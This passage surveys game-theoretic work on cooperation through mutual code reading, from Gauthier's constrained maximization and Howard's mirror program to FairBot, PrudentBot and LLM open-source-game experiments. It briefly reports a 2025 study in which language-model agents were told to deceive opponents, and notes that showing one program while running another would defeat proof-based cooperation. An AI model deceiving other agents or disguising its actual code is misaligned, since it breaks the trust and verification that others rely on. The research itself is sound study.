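- *q* is the probability that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one and exploits her. If he doesn't, both defect.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward maximizer averages 1 + 4*rq*. Constraint pays more if

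*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

So successful cooperation must be more than twice as likely as exploitation, and the requirement rises steeply when constrained maximizers are rare:

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* is 80 percent and *q* is 20 percent. The ratio of *p* to *q* is then 4, and constrained maximizers average 1.7 while the others average 1.4. If *q* rises to 40 percent, the ratio falls to 2, and constrained maximizers average 1.6 while the others average 1.8.

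Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which can happen when only one of two constrained maximizers recognizes the other. He still found the argument defective as an account of a strategic choice. He wrote that it arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on their choices. With *p* at 80 percent and *q* at 20, constraint is the better choice only if more than a fifth of the population is already constrained. People choosing between the two dispositions are therefore in something like a stag hunt.

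Another objection is that the best disposition is to seem constrained without being so. Good pretenders raise *q*. If they were so convincing that *p* and *q* were equal, the ratio would be 1 and constraint would never be the better disposition. Gauthier replied that constrained maximizers have a strong reason to get better at detecting pretenders. Whether they can get good enough depends on human psychology and cannot be derived from the formula.

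Even a sincere constrained maximizer needs a reason to cooperate when the moment comes, since her partner is already convinced and she would get 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. Gauthier answered that we should first decide which disposition is best, and then count an act as rational if it expresses that disposition. Someone who reopens the question at every choice is a straightforward maximizer, and other people will treat her as one. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects this view with the resolute person, who settles on a plan and follows it even when another act would give her a higher payoff.

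Critics reply that a disposition can be worth having without making the acts that follow from it rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but his actions under its influence are still irrational. A constrained maximizer might also find it rational to drop her disposition once she has won her partner's cooperation.

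Gauthier later narrowed his theory. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2022) distinguishes a 1984 version, which covered both assurances and threats, from a 1994 version, which covered only assurances. Under the earlier theory, if it was rational for a government to threaten nuclear retaliation, it was also rational to retaliate after the threat had failed. Assurances are easier to defend because two people who keep their promises to cooperate get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if neither had promised. But a government that carries out a failed threat is worse off than if it had never made one.

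Gauthier's rule also does not determine what two players who follow it will do, and no theory of intentions fills this gap. Row cooperates if she expects Column to cooperate, and Column cooperates if he expects Row to, so joint cooperation and joint defection both fit the rule.

### Programs that recognize their copies

Computer programs avoid the problem of broken intentions, because a program's text determines what it does. Binmore suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a text as a single number, so anyone who could decode it could read how the other player chooses. Binmore still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational.

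J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard) used the idea in 1988 to design an imaginary tournament in which each program would play every other once. A program could read its opponent's text but could not recognize the opponent as an individual. If two programs each tried to predict the other's move by simulating it, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

Howard's solution, which he called the mirror strategy, was a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In his game, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. When five copies of the mirror program and five programs that always defect all play each other once, each mirror program scores 13, with 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors.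 Each defector scores 9.

A program cannot store a complete copy of itself for comparison, because the copy would have to contain another copy. Howard avoided this by writing the instructions once and then repeating them in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. His paper includes a working version in BASIC. Just before publication, he learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

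Adding a space to one line makes a copy unrecognizable. Programs that differ only in such details would form separate groups that cooperate internally and defect against other groups, which Howard thought "scarcely unknown in the real world." He suggested comparing only the part of the program that plays the game, so that programs could differ in every other way. That part would work like a shared gene. Biologists had considered genes that produce a visible label, such as a green beard, and make an animal generous to others with the label. A mutant with the beard but not the generosity could exploit the generous animals. In Howard's design, the label is the gene itself, so no mutant can have one without the other.

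He also imagined programs on faster computers, which could work out what a slower opponent would do and then do the same. The slow program is then like the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and does best to cooperate. Suppose three copies of a fast program and three copies each of two types of slow program all play one another, and each slow type cooperates only with the fast programs and its own copies. Each fast program gets 2 points from all eight opponents, or 16 in total. Each slow program gets only 1 point from each of the three copies of the other slow type, and finishes with 13. The fast programs score higher because both slow types cooperate with them but defect against each other.

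In the early 1990s, the philosopher Peter Danielson designed programs to make Gauthier's theory precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a successful program must produce a move against many different opponents, but some pairs of programs never produce one. If one program is built to match its opponent's move and the other to do the opposite, they may run forever. Danielson built an approximation of constrained maximization that cooperates with its own copy. He preferred what he called reciprocal cooperation, in which a program cooperates only if its opponent would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. Both kinds get 3 with copies of themselves and with each other, and 1 against constant defection. Against a program that always cooperates, constrained maximization gets 3 and reciprocal cooperation gets 5.

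The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this kind of game its standard form in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and the programs read each other before playing. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. For example, two identical programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are a program equilibrium, because if a player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1 instead of 3.

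Many other pairs of programs are also equilibria, as in the folk theorem for long repeated games, including two programs that always defect. Some equilibria divide the gains unequally. Suppose Row's program cooperates two thirds of the time and Column's always cooperates, as long as each program finds the exact text it expects in the other. Row averages 3⅔ and Column 2. Column would rather have the 3 that mutual cooperation gives, but if he changed his program, Row's would defect and he would get no more than 1.

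### Cooperation by proof

A better program would recognize cooperators however their code was written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot, built at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Yudkowsky, who had written about the quarrel between Alchian and Williams, was a co-author. FairBot searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it unless arithmetic can prove something false.

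Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, like two of Gauthier's constrained maximizers. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement, if arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true," then arithmetic can prove the statement itself.

Vladimir Slepnev first used the theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate. The argument has five steps:

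1. By its code, the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, and the second cooperates if there is a proof that the first does.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. It contains a proof that the first cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. By step 1, both then cooperate. So if "both cooperate" has a proof, it is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the programs' code and simple logic, so arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
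5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, they defect against each other, even though cooperating by default sounds friendlier than FairBot's rule. The five steps prove this when "cooperate" is replaced with "defect". Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell included this among several surprising results in a 2022 paper.

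Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or somewhat different systems of logic. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. It must search for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that a constant defector cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with the defector. Ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot would defect.

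With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the programs score as follows:

| | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant defection** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exact-copy program** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Against these opponents, FairBot does as well as Danielson's constrained maximizer, and PrudentBot as well as his reciprocal cooperator.

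Exploiting a player who always cooperates may seem unkind. Barasz and colleagues answer with a joke about a person with a cold, who would rather stay at home than infect his friends. The virus could mutate and put him in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks he should cooperate by spreading it. The example shows that not everything that helps us deserves cooperation in return, but it does not justify exploiting a trusting person, whose welfare most people care about.

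No program does best against every opponent. For any two programs of this proof-based kind that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a constant defector. It therefore defects against PrudentBot, which does not cooperate with constant defectors.

The proofs in the 2014 paper put no limit on how long the programs can search, but a real program has to stop. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that programs with a large enough limit still cooperate.

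Caspar Oesterheld found a method that needs no proofs. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 levels on average, and both always cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 points against it one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2. Oesterheld's program can safely cooperate outright up to a third of the time, the same limit as for generous tit for tat, since it does within a single play what that strategy does over many. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that his program can also cooperate with a proof-based one.

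### Language models that read code

Until recently, people wrote and analyzed these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used language models instead. They first tested whether the models could understand strategies written as code. Twelve models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when random strings replaced all the names in the code.

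They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, during which the programs could read each other's code. Between stages, the agents studied the opponent's last program and rewrote their own. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, the agents mostly wrote simple variants of tit for tat that relied on the history of play.

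Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. They repeated the experiment with a game in which two players collect colored coins on a grid, and one player's gain can cause the other a loss twice as large. In that game, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

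This is weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could reciprocate without reading each other's code, and tit for tat is common in the text language models are trained on. One-round matches would separate the effect of reading code from that of reciprocity.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret other agents' strategies, and works through the FairBot proof. But a model's reading of a program is only approximate, so an agent that relies on it loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation and becomes translucent in Gauthier's sense. If agents recognize cooperators 88 percent of the time and are fooled by defectors 12 percent of the time, two cooperators recognize each other about 77 percent of the time, and *p*/*q* is about 6.5. By Gauthier's formula, conditional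 cooperation is then worthwhile if about a tenth of the other agents practice it. The share needed would probably be higher in practice, because the 239 test programs were not written to fool the models reading them.

### A solution or a different game

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates because the other player's move does not depend on one's own. When players instead submit programs that read each other, the opponent may respond to the program a player chooses, and no program dominates the others. Constant defection earns 5 against constant cooperation but only 1 against a FairBot, against which a cooperator would earn 3. Even a causal decision theorist, who would defect against an exact replica, has reason to submit a program that cooperates, because the choice of program affects what the opponent does.

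The dilemma itself is therefore unsolved, and Luce and Raiffa were right that the way out is to change the rules. Cooperation here depends on the rule that each program must run exactly as its opponent read it, and somebody has to guarantee this. If a player could show one program and run another without being detected, like a perfect version of Gauthier's pretender, FairBot's proofs would be about the wrong program.

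The change is modest, though. The players need no repeated play, no outside authority to punish defectors and no goodwill, and since FairBot they have not needed to be alike. Howard thought his tournament gave Rapoport's symmetry argument a clear meaning. FairBot goes further and shows that Gauthier's rule for cooperating is not circular, at least for a program that can search for proofs.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single play, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Their setup relied on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous computations. They thought people's ability to read one another bore only the slightest resemblance to it, and that governments and corporations might be closer, though not close enough to apply the theorems directly. The people who run a company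 can still decide to break the rules it publishes.
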